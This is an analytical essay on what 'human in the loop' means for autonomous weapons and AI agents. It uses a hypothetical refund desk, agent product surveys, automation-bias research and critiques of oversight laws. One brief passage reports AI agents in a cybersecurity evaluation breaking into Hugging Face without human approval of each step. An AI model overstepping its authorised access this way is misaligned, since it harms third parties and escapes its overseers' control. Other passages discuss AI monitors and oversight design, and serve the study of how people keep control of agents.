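States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that states had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. But on September 4 their expert group adopted a final report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report left open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

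The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organizations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the conference ended in the early hours of November 21 with a weaker mandate, which gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

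More than 100 states had wanted a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits and that the United States had not supported binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

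Current regulatory proposals no longer follow the loop categories closely. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Under that rule, a weapon that directly targets people would be illegal even if an operator could override it. Human Rights Watch itself now defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input, a definition that covers weapons both on and out of the loop.

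### Five hard cases

The two tests depend on what counts as "the action", and people can reasonably disagree about that. A workable rule is to test the smallest act that affects someone by itself, such as one strike or one payment. Otherwise a signature on a broad enough order would keep a person in the loop for a whole war. Applied to five difficult arrangements, the rule gives these results:

| Arrangement | Does a person approve each action first? | Can a person stop it? | Category |
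|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves a class of targets | No | If someone watches and has time | On or out of the loop |
| A person launches a weapon that selects its target later | No | If someone can recall it in time | On or out of the loop |
| A person approves 500 decisions as a batch | Yes, all at once | Yes, by withholding approval | In the loop |
| A person sets rules in advance | No | If someone also watches and has time | On or out of the loop |
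| A person reviews afterwards | No | No | Out of the loop |

Suppose an officer approves attacks on "any enemy radar in this valley", and a weapon finds and destroys four. She approved the operation but not the individual strikes. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the Pentagon's 2012 directive counts weapons that attack *types* of targets selected by an operator as semi-autonomous, so a weapon could be semi-autonomous under the directive and still fail the in-the-loop test. How much this matters depends on how broad the type is. Approving "any enemy radar" amounts to approving the target if the officer knows that the valley contains exactly one, whereas approving "any vehicle" leaves nearly all the choice of targets to the weapon.

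A weapon that selects its target after launch is the standard case in the UN debate. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explained that the operator may not know what the weapon will hit, or when or where. She launches it, but that is not the same as approving a target she has never seen. The weapon's category stays the same whether it searches one square kilometer for five minutes or a hundred for a day, although she can foresee much more about the shorter search.

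Batch approval looks similar, except that all the decisions exist before the person approves them. A refund clerk with a list of 500 recommendations could in principle read every one, so she is in the loop. At 90 seconds each, that would take twelve and a half hours, and she has only six hours. If she checks 25 at random and approves the rest unread, and 5 of the 500 are wrong, there is about a 77% chance that her sample misses all five. If the screen only lets her accept or reject the entire batch, she also can't stop one bad payment without holding up the other 499.

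Setting rules in advance moves the human decision earlier. The retailer's manager chose the $100 limit, and no clerk approves payments below it. But the categories don't show how much the rules leave the agent to decide. An agent told to pay any claim with a valid receipt within 30 days has little to decide, while one told to pay claims that "seem honest" has a lot. If nobody watches them, both agents are out of the loop, and so is a traffic light on a timer.

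Someone who reviews payments the next morning can't refuse any of them. She can try to recover the money, and she has power over the system because she can change the rules for future claims. If the bank holds the money until noon, she can review and cancel each payment before it takes effect, which puts her on the loop.

### Enough time to stop

A person is on the loop only if a stop would arrive in time. Start the clock when the system first gives a sign of what it is about to do. The person takes a time *n* to notice the sign, *j* to judge whether the action is right, and *s* to stop it, so the stop arrives after *n* + *j* + *s*. If the action takes effect after a time *T*, the person can prevent it only when

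*n* + *j* + *s* < *T*.

If the system gives no sign before it acts, *T* is zero and nobody can be on the loop. If nobody is watching, *n* has no limit. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

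The September arrangement would meet the condition if the retailer held each small payment for four hours on a list that clerks can see, and a clerk reached each claim within an hour. Judging a claim takes 90 seconds and cancelling the payment takes another 30, so a clerk could stop a payment within 62 minutes, well before the four hours end. The clerks would also have enough time, since checking all 2,000 claims, large and small, takes 50 of their 60 hours.

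This is still weaker than being in the loop. If half the clerks are ill, 30 hours remain. Checking the larger claims takes seven and a half hours, which leaves enough time to check 900 of the 1,700 small ones. The agent pays the other 800 unchecked, whereas claims that needed approval would have waited.

A ship's missile defense can fail the condition. If a missile flies at 300 meters per second, first appears on radar 6 kilometers away and must be fired on before it comes within 3 kilometers, the operator has 10 seconds to intervene. If she needs 3 seconds to notice the object, 8 to judge whether it might be a friendly aircraft and 1 to press the button, her stop command arrives after 12 seconds, when the system has already fired. She has an override and is watching the screen, but she is out of the loop for that shot. The retailer can lengthen *T* by changing a setting, but the navy needs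 a better radar. One that detected the missile at 9 kilometers would give her 20 seconds and put her back on the loop.

Because *n* varies, the condition can hold for some actions and fail for others. Suppose the retailer cuts the wait to 30 minutes, and a clerk checks the list once an hour. Judging and canceling take 2 minutes, so she can stop only payments that she notices within 28 minutes. If claims arrive evenly, she can stop 28 out of every 60, or about 47%. She is therefore on the loop for fewer than half of the payments, even if her job is officially to supervise all of them. The value of *j* has to come from how long a proper judgment takes, because a designer could otherwise make an arrangement appear to meet the condition by assuming a very short *j*.

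### A point at which a person can refuse

The loop categories are valuable largely because they are simple. A new clerk can understand "the agent pays nothing until you approve it" without knowing anything about AI. It also works as a rule, because an auditor can check it by comparing the time of each approval with the time of each payment. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" may be the better goal for a weapon, but a log alone can't show that an operator met it. On-the-loop rules are harder to audit than approval rules because the auditor also needs the times in the stopping condition, but those can be measured.

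The categories also identify where a person can refuse. A soldier can decline to give a command that a weapon needs, and a clerk can withhold a payment that the policy allows but that looks wrong to her. An investigator can then ask who had that chance and what they knew. People may not use this power, as June at the refund desk showed, and a rule about the final payment does not cover the ten steps the agent took to reach its recommendation. But if a person has no chance to refuse, they can't prevent a mistake even when they spot it.

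## Why the loop categories fit AI agents badly

The power to refuse matters most when one refusal decides the outcome, as with a single payment. But an AI agent on a long task makes many smaller choices, and a person who can refuse one of them may have no control over the rest.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed categories, including the loop categories, are no longer enough by themselves to govern such systems. They would keep categories but build them on continuous scales. Their case, together with similar ones from other researchers, amounts to an argument in five steps:

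1. A loop label assumes an identifiable decision, with a point before it where a person can approve or stop it.
2. An agent's task contains many decisions, one inside another, so a person who approves the goal or the plan leaves the rest to the agent.
3. The same system has different authority in different uses, and its authority can change while it works.
4. Agents hand work to other agents, and the reviewer may itself be an AI.
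5. So one loop label for a whole system does not establish who decides.

The conclusion is only about labels for whole systems. A loop label might still describe a single action accurately.

### A decision with a gate before it

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that researchers developed the loop models for systems with identifiable points where a person could intervene. They argue that an agent instead produces a stream of small actions. Each may matter little, but together they can do serious harm.

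Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's email. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and turning down minor requests. Approving every item would take up most of the time the agent was meant to save, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn too late that it has turned away the same student five times.

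Each reply the email agent sends is an identifiable act, so each could have a gate. But there are too many replies to gate them all, and no single reply determines how she treats her students.

Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise control earlier, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must come back to her. She would then let it work, inspect its logs and revise the rules. This could give her a lot of influence over what the agent does, but as with any rules set in advance, she is out of the loop for routine replies unless she also watches. Some researchers have therefore added a category, "human over the loop", for people who set a system's goals and limits. The category reflects her influence, but the agent still decides what each reply says.

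### Decisions inside decisions

At the refund desk, "pay this claim" looks like one decision, but the agent takes 12 steps to carry it out. The retailer could put human gates in three places. The ten clerks have 60 hours a day between them, which gives these figures:

| What a clerk must approve | Human gates per claim | Human gates per day | Clerk time available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim as a whole | 1 | 2,000 | 108 seconds |
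| The two outward steps, payment and letter | 2 | 4,000 | 54 seconds |
| All 12 steps | 12 | 24,000 | 9 seconds |

The retailer could truthfully call any of these designs "human in the loop", because in each one no money leaves until a clerk approves. But the clerks decide different things. A clerk who must approve every step sees the order number as soon as the agent finds it, while one who approves the whole claim may never check that number.

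If the agent writes the letter after the clerk has approved the claim, nobody reads it before the customer does. The clerk is then in the loop for the payment but not for the letter. The letter might promise something that the returns policy doesn't allow, and Air Canada has had to pay for a promise of that kind.

Adding gates does not necessarily increase human control. At January's pace of 90 seconds per review, 24,000 gates a day would take 600 hours to review, enough work for 100 clerks. Mistakes would also be harder to find. Suppose each of the 240 recommendations that clerks overturned daily in January contained one wrong step among its ten internal steps. A clerk would then encounter a mistake in about one of every 83 internal steps, compared with about one of every 8 recommendations. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which describes how to build software around AI agents, warns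 that reviews can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed.

A gate can also come much earlier. The manager could approve a plan to find the order, check the policy, and then pay or refuse. Even if the plan is right, the agent may use the wrong order number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details the agent later gives its tools. The paper lists other roles people can have "in the loop", such as setting the goal, confirming a transaction or inspecting the finished work.

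Researchers use the term just as loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) found setups ranging from trivial monitoring, to a single human action at the end, to close human involvement throughout. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human in the loop" when AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, and "AI in the loop" when people keep the final decision. By that usage, the September desk has a human in the loop and the January desk doesn't, even though a clerk had to approve every claim in January.

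### The same system with different authority

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of agent products and documents 30 of them as they stood at the end of 2025. It relies on public information and correspondence with developers rather than tests of the products, so its findings describe how developers present the controls. It rates autonomy on the five user roles, from operator at level 1 to observer at level 5.

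Many products covered several levels. One chat product might be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between levels 3 and 5 when the user asked it for "deep research". On business platforms, human involvement differed between design and use. An employee building an agent chose its triggers, actions and limits by hand. Once the agent was running, an incoming email or a database change could start it, and on six of the platforms it could then finish the task on its own.

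Approval gates also varied within products. Some coding agents asked before they edited files or ran commands, while some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two browser agents gave the user no way to take part once a task began. An office that buys an "AI agent" therefore can't tell from that name whether its staff will be asked to approve any of the agent's actions.

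An agent's loop category depends on the user's settings as much as on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some had in effect moved from in the loop to on the loop, while others may have stopped watching. Anthropic concluded that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, rather than a fixed property of the model.

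Authority can also change in the middle of a task, moving the user from out of the loop to in it. Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews each action. According to it-daily's *Fewer confirmation prompts*, if this reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one interactive session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The reason to change an agent's authority can lie entirely outside the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose owner, after tests in normal market conditions, authorized it to trade on its own. A severe market disruption makes those tests a poor guide to its performance, even though the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's authority, for example by requiring human approval or limiting it to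 recommendations.

An agent's permission can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose the agent gets permission for an order, but its trading limit falls while the order waits in a queue. Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority so that the system can reject an order approved under version 41 once version 42 applies. Shajari tested this only with simulated trading, which shows that software can enforce such changes but not how often companies make them.

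### Agents that work for other agents

Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent. Some products have begun to work this way, but at the end of 2025 only six of the 30 in the index, all business platforms, supported a common protocol for communication between agents.

Delegation can change who decides which cases reach a person. Suppose the retailer adds a second agent that checks the first one's recommendations and sends the 200 most doubtful claims to the clerks each day. The clerks are in the loop for those 200, but the second agent decides which claims they see. In September, by contrast, the manager's $100 limit determined which claims reached a clerk. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a related design in which an agent's request for human input goes to a coordinating program, which decides whether to pass it to a person. If the program wrongly withholds a request,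 the person never learns about it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve each action in long chains of work. When agents delegate, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain. It also lists "AI-assisted oversight" as one form of human oversight. That description clearly fits an AI that helps a clerk find suspicious claims, but it doesn't fit one that approves claims for her, at least when she never sees them.

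Claude Code's auto mode is closer to the second case. Willison, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes documentation saying that a separate model checks whether each action matches the user's request, and blocks actions that go beyond the task or seem to come from hostile content on a web page. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its own tests. If other researchers confirm that result, the change may be good for safety, but it still moves approval from a person to an AI.

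The loop categories don't distinguish an agent whose actions are checked automatically from one whose actions aren't checked at all, because no person approves the actions in either case. Claude Code's auto mode checks actions, while a third setting skips permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that skipping the checks can lead to destructive results and that nobody should use this setting outside an isolated environment.

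When many agents are involved, it can be hard to decide what a label should apply to. Engin and Hand argue that when agents negotiate and cooperate, authority depends on the relations between them, not on any one system. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human deciding each step. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

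### How much one label leaves out

Figures Anthropic published in February show how little a general label such as "human in the loop" can convey. Anthropic estimated that 73% of its agents' tool calls had a human in the loop "in some way". A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude made the estimate and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treated such figures as upper limits. Even an exact figure would group people who approved each call with people who were less closely involved. The estimate was also lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

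*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) treats the scope of an agent's authority and the form of human oversight as separate dimensions. Its model is based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in industries from banking to defense. An agent that drafts internal notes and one that changes a bank's software may both wait for human approval. "Human in the loop" describes both, but it does not show how much more the second can affect.

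The argument therefore holds against giving most general-purpose agents a single label, because their gates vary with the task and the settings. It is weaker for an agent with one narrow job. For example, "human in the loop" correctly described the whole refund desk in January, though it left out the steps before the recommendation.

### Labeling actions instead of systems

Defenders of the loop categories can reply as the defenders of levels did, by labeling something smaller than the whole system. If they label each type of action, the September desk has one label for large payments and another for small ones.

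Developers already design agents this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when an agent should stop and ask a person. It should do so if

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or *cost* > *B*,

where *p* is the probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest acceptable probability, and *B* is the most that the agent may spend alone. At the refund desk, *τ* might be 90% and *B* $100. A $60 claim with a 97% chance of being right passes both numerical tests. But the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, and every claim ends with a message to the customer. If the agent sends it by email, all 2,000 claims go to a clerk, and the $100 limit has no effect. The retailer would have to exempt standard letters to get the September arrangement. The rule also needs a source for *p*. If the agent estimates it, an overconfident agent will keep claims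 away from the clerks that they should have seen.

Cost is one reason to use human oversight selectively. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer service agent. He recommends human judgment for a suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, but not for routine work such as assembling documents. He has an interest in this view because MongoDB sells to businesses that automate, but Singapore's financial regulator also tells banks to match their controls to the risk.

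This reply requires a longer description. The refund agent has 12 steps and two sizes of claim, which makes 24 labels. Many would be identical, so the manager could reduce them to a few rules. This is much harder for an agent that can use any website or run any command. "Run a command" is one type of action, but one command lists some files and another deletes them. The labels would have to depend on an action's effects, which the agent's owner may not be able to list in advance.

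Labels for individual actions also miss their combined effect. An agent could pay the same customer twenty refunds of $90, each below the limit, for a total of $1,800. The retailer can fix this with a limit per customer, but that rule applies to the series of payments rather than to any one of them. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and machines instead of just inserting a person into it. Loop labels could be part of such regulation, since they identify which actions wait for a person's approval, but someone still has to check how the approval requirements work together.

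Under this reply, the categories can describe actions, but the argument's conclusion still holds because a system with several labels has no single label.

### Fixing the label by design

Developers could also make a loop label accurate by building human review into the software. *Agent-Native Applications* describes applications whose specification requires human review of certain actions and whose surrounding software enforces it. If the payment system rejects any refund that a clerk hasn't approved, the label holds regardless of how the agent reached its recommendation or how many other agents helped. Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision supports this reply.

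It preserves a guarantee about particular actions, which is valuable for an auditor, but the guarantee holds only if nobody downstream can remove the approval step. HubSpot, a business software company, requires approval by default for the agents its customers build. Customers can change this default, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

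A fixed gate also doesn't determine how often people take part, since agents create other gates by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of cases), while only 11% of stops were to get approval. These questions can give a user real influence over the work, but a developer can't promise in advance how many there will be, and the agent may fail to ask when it should.

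### Trading programs and missiles came first

Skeptics may reply that none of this is new. Engin and Hand themselves mention high-frequency trading, where programs act too fast for people to intervene meaningfully. Missile defenses and weapons that select their targets after launch raise the same difficulty.

Baum and colleagues agree that the problem is "not entirely new". They point to Sheridan's work on supervisors of automated machines, who plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene and learn from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes less useful, and more of the supervisor's control has to come from planning beforehand and learning afterward. Managers who delegate do something similar when they set goals for employees and judge the results later.

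This history helps show that people can keep some control without approving every action. It gives less support to the loop categories, which also describe trading programs and missiles poorly. The comparison with employees is imperfect too. A manager can ask an employee whether she understands why a rule matters and correct her if she doesn't, but Baum and colleagues doubt that a conversation with an AI agent will reliably change its later behavior.

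Agents can also do a wider range of things than the older machines. If a trading program can only buy and sell shares, its owner can limit the size of its orders and its total losses. An agent with a web browser could buy shares, cancel an insurance policy or write to a journalist, so whoever sets its limits has to anticipate the kinds of action it might take as well as their size.

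## When a person approves but the system decides

Formal authority is the power that a rule gives someone, while actual influence is the difference they make to the outcome. At the refund desk, the rule gave the clerks the final decision on every claim in both January and June, so both arrangements were "human in the loop". But the clerks' actual influence fell between those months, as the time they spent looking at each claim dropped from 90 seconds to 5 and the number of recommendations they overturned dropped from 240 a day to 20.

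June is an example of *nominal oversight*, in which a person holds the formal power to decide but rarely affects the outcome. The clerks may still have been doing their job, because an improved agent would have left them less to overturn.

### Twenty overrides, two explanations

The number of overrides can't show which explanation is right. Suppose the agent is wrong about a share *e* of claims, and the clerks catch a share *c* of its mistakes. If they never overturn a correct recommendation, the share of claims they overturn is *e* × *c*. In June that was 1%, which fits any of these situations:

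| Agent's error rate | Mistakes per day | Mistakes that clerks catch | Share caught | Mistakes that clerks approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 2% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| 4% | 80 | 20 | 25% | 60 |
| 12% | 240 | 20 | 8% | 220 |

If the agent's error rate is 1%, the clerks catch every mistake. They rarely change an outcome, but they would do so more often if the agent started making more mistakes. If the error rate is 12%, they approve 220 wrong recommendations a day, on claims worth about $17,600. The error rate in June would be 12% if the clerks caught every mistake in January and the agent hasn't improved since. The retailer could find out how many mistakes the clerks miss by adding claims with known mistakes to the queue.

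At an average of 5 seconds each, 2,000 claims take 10,000 seconds, which is enough for only 111 reviews at the January average of 90 seconds. At least 1,889 claims got a shorter review than that. The clerks may have learned to recognize doubtful claims at a glance and saved their time for those, as experienced people often do. But they would then miss mistakes that don't look doubtful, and an agent that has looked up the wrong order can still produce a convincing recommendation.

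The clerks had a lot of influence in January, when they overrode 240 recommendations a day, but they may not have used it well. If 120 of those daily overrides were wrong, the clerks spoiled as many recommendations as they corrected, and the retailer would have got the same number right without them.

### Losing touch with the work

Reviewers may stop catching mistakes because automation has taken away the practice they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator to monitor the machine and deal with whatever it can't handle. Monitoring is exhausting and gives the operator no practice at the work itself, so the operator needs more training than before the job was automated.

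When automation fails, an operator who has lost track of the situation or lost her skill takes over badly. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. "Out of the loop" here describes her knowledge rather than her permissions. If an agent needs a clerk's approval for every refund, she is in the loop in terms of permission, but she may be out of it in Bainbridge's sense if she no longer remembers how to check an order.

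*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews evidence that drivers who supervise an automated car can fail to notice what is around them or to anticipate what will happen next. But some studies have found the opposite among drivers with a reason to stay attentive, probably because the car did the steering and left them more capacity to look around.

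The evidence on lost skill is thinner. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model plane level, then returned one or two years later. For the first 15 minutes, they did worse than at the end of their training. But they had stopped doing the task altogether, while a clerk still sees refund claims every day. To show that automation itself erodes skill, researchers would have to follow two groups for a long time, one of which agreed not to use the automation. De Winter and colleagues note that this is difficult to arrange. They also cite research in which people forgot step-by-step procedures sooner than continuous tasks such as steering. Checking a refund is mostly procedure, so clerks may be more at risk of losing skill than drivers.

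The main attempt to measure the out-of-the-loop problem across many experiments is the pooled analysis that Linda Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014, which figured in the dispute over levels. It covers 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning considered its selection criteria reasonable. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each study and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau runs from −1, where more automation always goes with a lower score, to 1, where it always goes with a higher one.

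| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was usually associated with better routine work and worse takeovers. Tau measures only how consistent a pattern is, so these figures don't show how much worse the takeovers were. Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

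The pattern was strongest in six studies comparing automation that analyzes information with automation that also chooses the action. In these studies, tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for takeovers. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that designers who worry about takeovers should keep people involved in choosing actions. The advice is plausible, but only two of the six studies measured takeovers, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

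These experiments all predate today's AI agents. Their participants had to do a task by hand after the automation broke down, and a breakdown is easy to notice. The clerks instead have to notice a wrong recommendation from an agent that seems to be working normally. The analysis also can't explain what changed between January and June, because the degree of automation stayed the same. If anything, it suggests that the clerks were vulnerable from the start, because the agent was already choosing the action in January.

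### Trusting the recommendation

A reviewer who knows the work well can still defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against other evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. A clerk shows this bias when she approves the refund an agent recommends for a coat, although the customer's message is about shoes, or when she misses an obvious fraud because the agent didn't flag it.

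*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects much of the evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Police officers in London who supervised a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Other studies found that the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Regulators often recommend giving reviewers an explanation of each output, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

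Not all experiments show general deference to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. A second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, gave the same result, but participants tended to follow advice from either source when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Civil servants in another experiment also showed no general deference to the algorithm.

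These results are evidence against the idea that people find computers uniquely persuasive. They are less reassuring about the refund desk, because the comparison was between an algorithm's advice and a human expert's. Someone who follows both too readily shows no extra deference to the algorithm, but she will still approve the agent's mistakes.

Reviewers may also be selective about which advice they accept. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Reviewers like these could catch only the mistakes that surprise them. If the agent confuses two orders for similar coats at similar prices, its recommendation will look right to the clerk.

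People also reject good advice. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors.

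Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, concludes that nobody can yet say in general how reliable human overseers are. Reviewers may be prone to automation bias or to *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human predictions even over an algorithm that has proved more accurate. Which tendency is stronger may depend on the reviewer's expertise and the task. Laux's conclusion seems right, so the retailer can't look up how many mistakes its clerks will miss and has to test them on its own claims.

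### When careful checking stops paying

Heavy workloads and time pressure can produce the same result in people with no bias. Laux notes that overseers may lack the time to form their own judgment, or may become tired and bored.

Lack of time doesn't obviously explain the clerks' quick reviews in June. They had 60 hours a day for review and used less than three, so they could have kept up January's pace if those hours were really available. But the manager may have given them other work or started to judge them by how many claims they closed. In either case, they would have been spending 5 seconds per claim in response to what the retailer asked of them.

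Careful checking also becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. A clerk who takes 90 seconds per claim encounters a mistake every 12.5 minutes on average when 12% of recommendations are wrong, but only every 2.5 hours when 1% are wrong. Since the average claim is worth $80, the retailer could easily spend more on finding a mistake than the mistake would cost. The two explanations for June can therefore both be true. The agent improved, so the clerks relaxed, and they may now miss most of the remaining mistakes.

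A retailer could reasonably decide that such careful review isn't worth the money for small claims. Saying so, as in the September rule, would then be better than keeping an approval step that customers and auditors will mistake for a real check.

In 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more. People who give up routine approval can therefore remain active supervisors. The refund clerks, by contrast, approved faster and intervened less. However, Anthropic counted interruptions but didn't test whether users stopped the right actions, and experienced users may have given the agent different work.

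Anthropic also compared human reviewers with the AI reviewer in auto mode. This comparison is more useful to buyers than approval rates because it measures what each reviewer catches. If independent researchers confirm that the AI reviewer catches more dangerous commands, people who insist on human approval for safety will have to explain why they prefer the weaker check. They may still have a good reason, such as wanting a person to be accountable for each action.

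### A requirement that can protect a bad system

Green argues that a law requiring human review can do harm if reviewers often miss mistakes. He examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and found that they rarely cited evidence that people can do what the policies ask. Many let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person makes the final decision. If that person can't catch the algorithm's mistakes, the requirement makes the algorithm easier to defend and adopt without making it safer.

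Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court was concerned about errors and bias in such predictions, but it allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. Green replies that a judge's freedom to disagree does little about errors she can't detect.

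Oversight requirements can also shift blame from an agency's leaders to its frontline workers. The leaders choose the algorithm and decide how people will work with it, but the workers sign the decisions. At the refund desk in June, a clerk's name was on every bad payment, although the manager had chosen the agent and organized the work.

The wording of a rule can make this worse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, this could let a company escape the restriction by adding a token human step. Regulators have said that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement, and the EU's Court of Justice later addressed part of the gap in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

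Guidance from European and British regulators treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that more overrides don't necessarily mean better decisions. Suppose the agent at the refund desk is wrong about 1% of claims, and the retailer tells its clerks to overturn 100 recommendations a day to prove that they are involved. If they pick claims at random, they will on average correct one mistake and create 99. Green recommends improving an algorithm that needs many overrides, or no longer using it.

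Green would instead make agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. An agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. This is a reasonable demand, although the Allegheny staff show that his pessimism about reviewers doesn't hold everywhere. Evidence that people review badly also doesn't establish that an algorithm would do better without a reviewer. Green accepts this and doesn't propose to abandon human oversight.

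### Planning for overseers to fail

Laux starts from the same evidence but focuses on how to organize the overseers. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions, so that people can trust the system without having to trust every official. Laux proposes treating human overseers the same way, assuming that some will lack competence and others will have bad incentives.

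He distinguishes *first-degree* overseers, who can affect a decision before it is final, from *second-degree* overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, through audits or appeals. The refund clerks were first-degree overseers in both January and June, because they could have changed any outcome. An auditor is better placed to investigate the separate question of whether they would have changed a wrong one.

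Laux formulated six principles, mainly for public institutions. A private refund desk might apply them like this:

| Principle | What it could mean at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Justification | The retailer tests whether clerks catch mistakes before it relies on them |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing the retailer |
| Collective decisions | Several clerks judge a difficult claim together |
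| Limited competence of institutions | No single auditor controls the whole review, and auditors check one another |
| Justiciability and accountability | Customers can appeal, and somebody answers for failed oversight |
| Transparency | The retailer discloses how clerks review claims and how many mistakes they catch |

The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but also removes people who have learned how the system works. Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence.

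The draft of the EU's AI Act that Laux analyzed required at least two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd. He points out that two people are almost always too few for pooling judgments to improve accuracy, and suggests adding a third.

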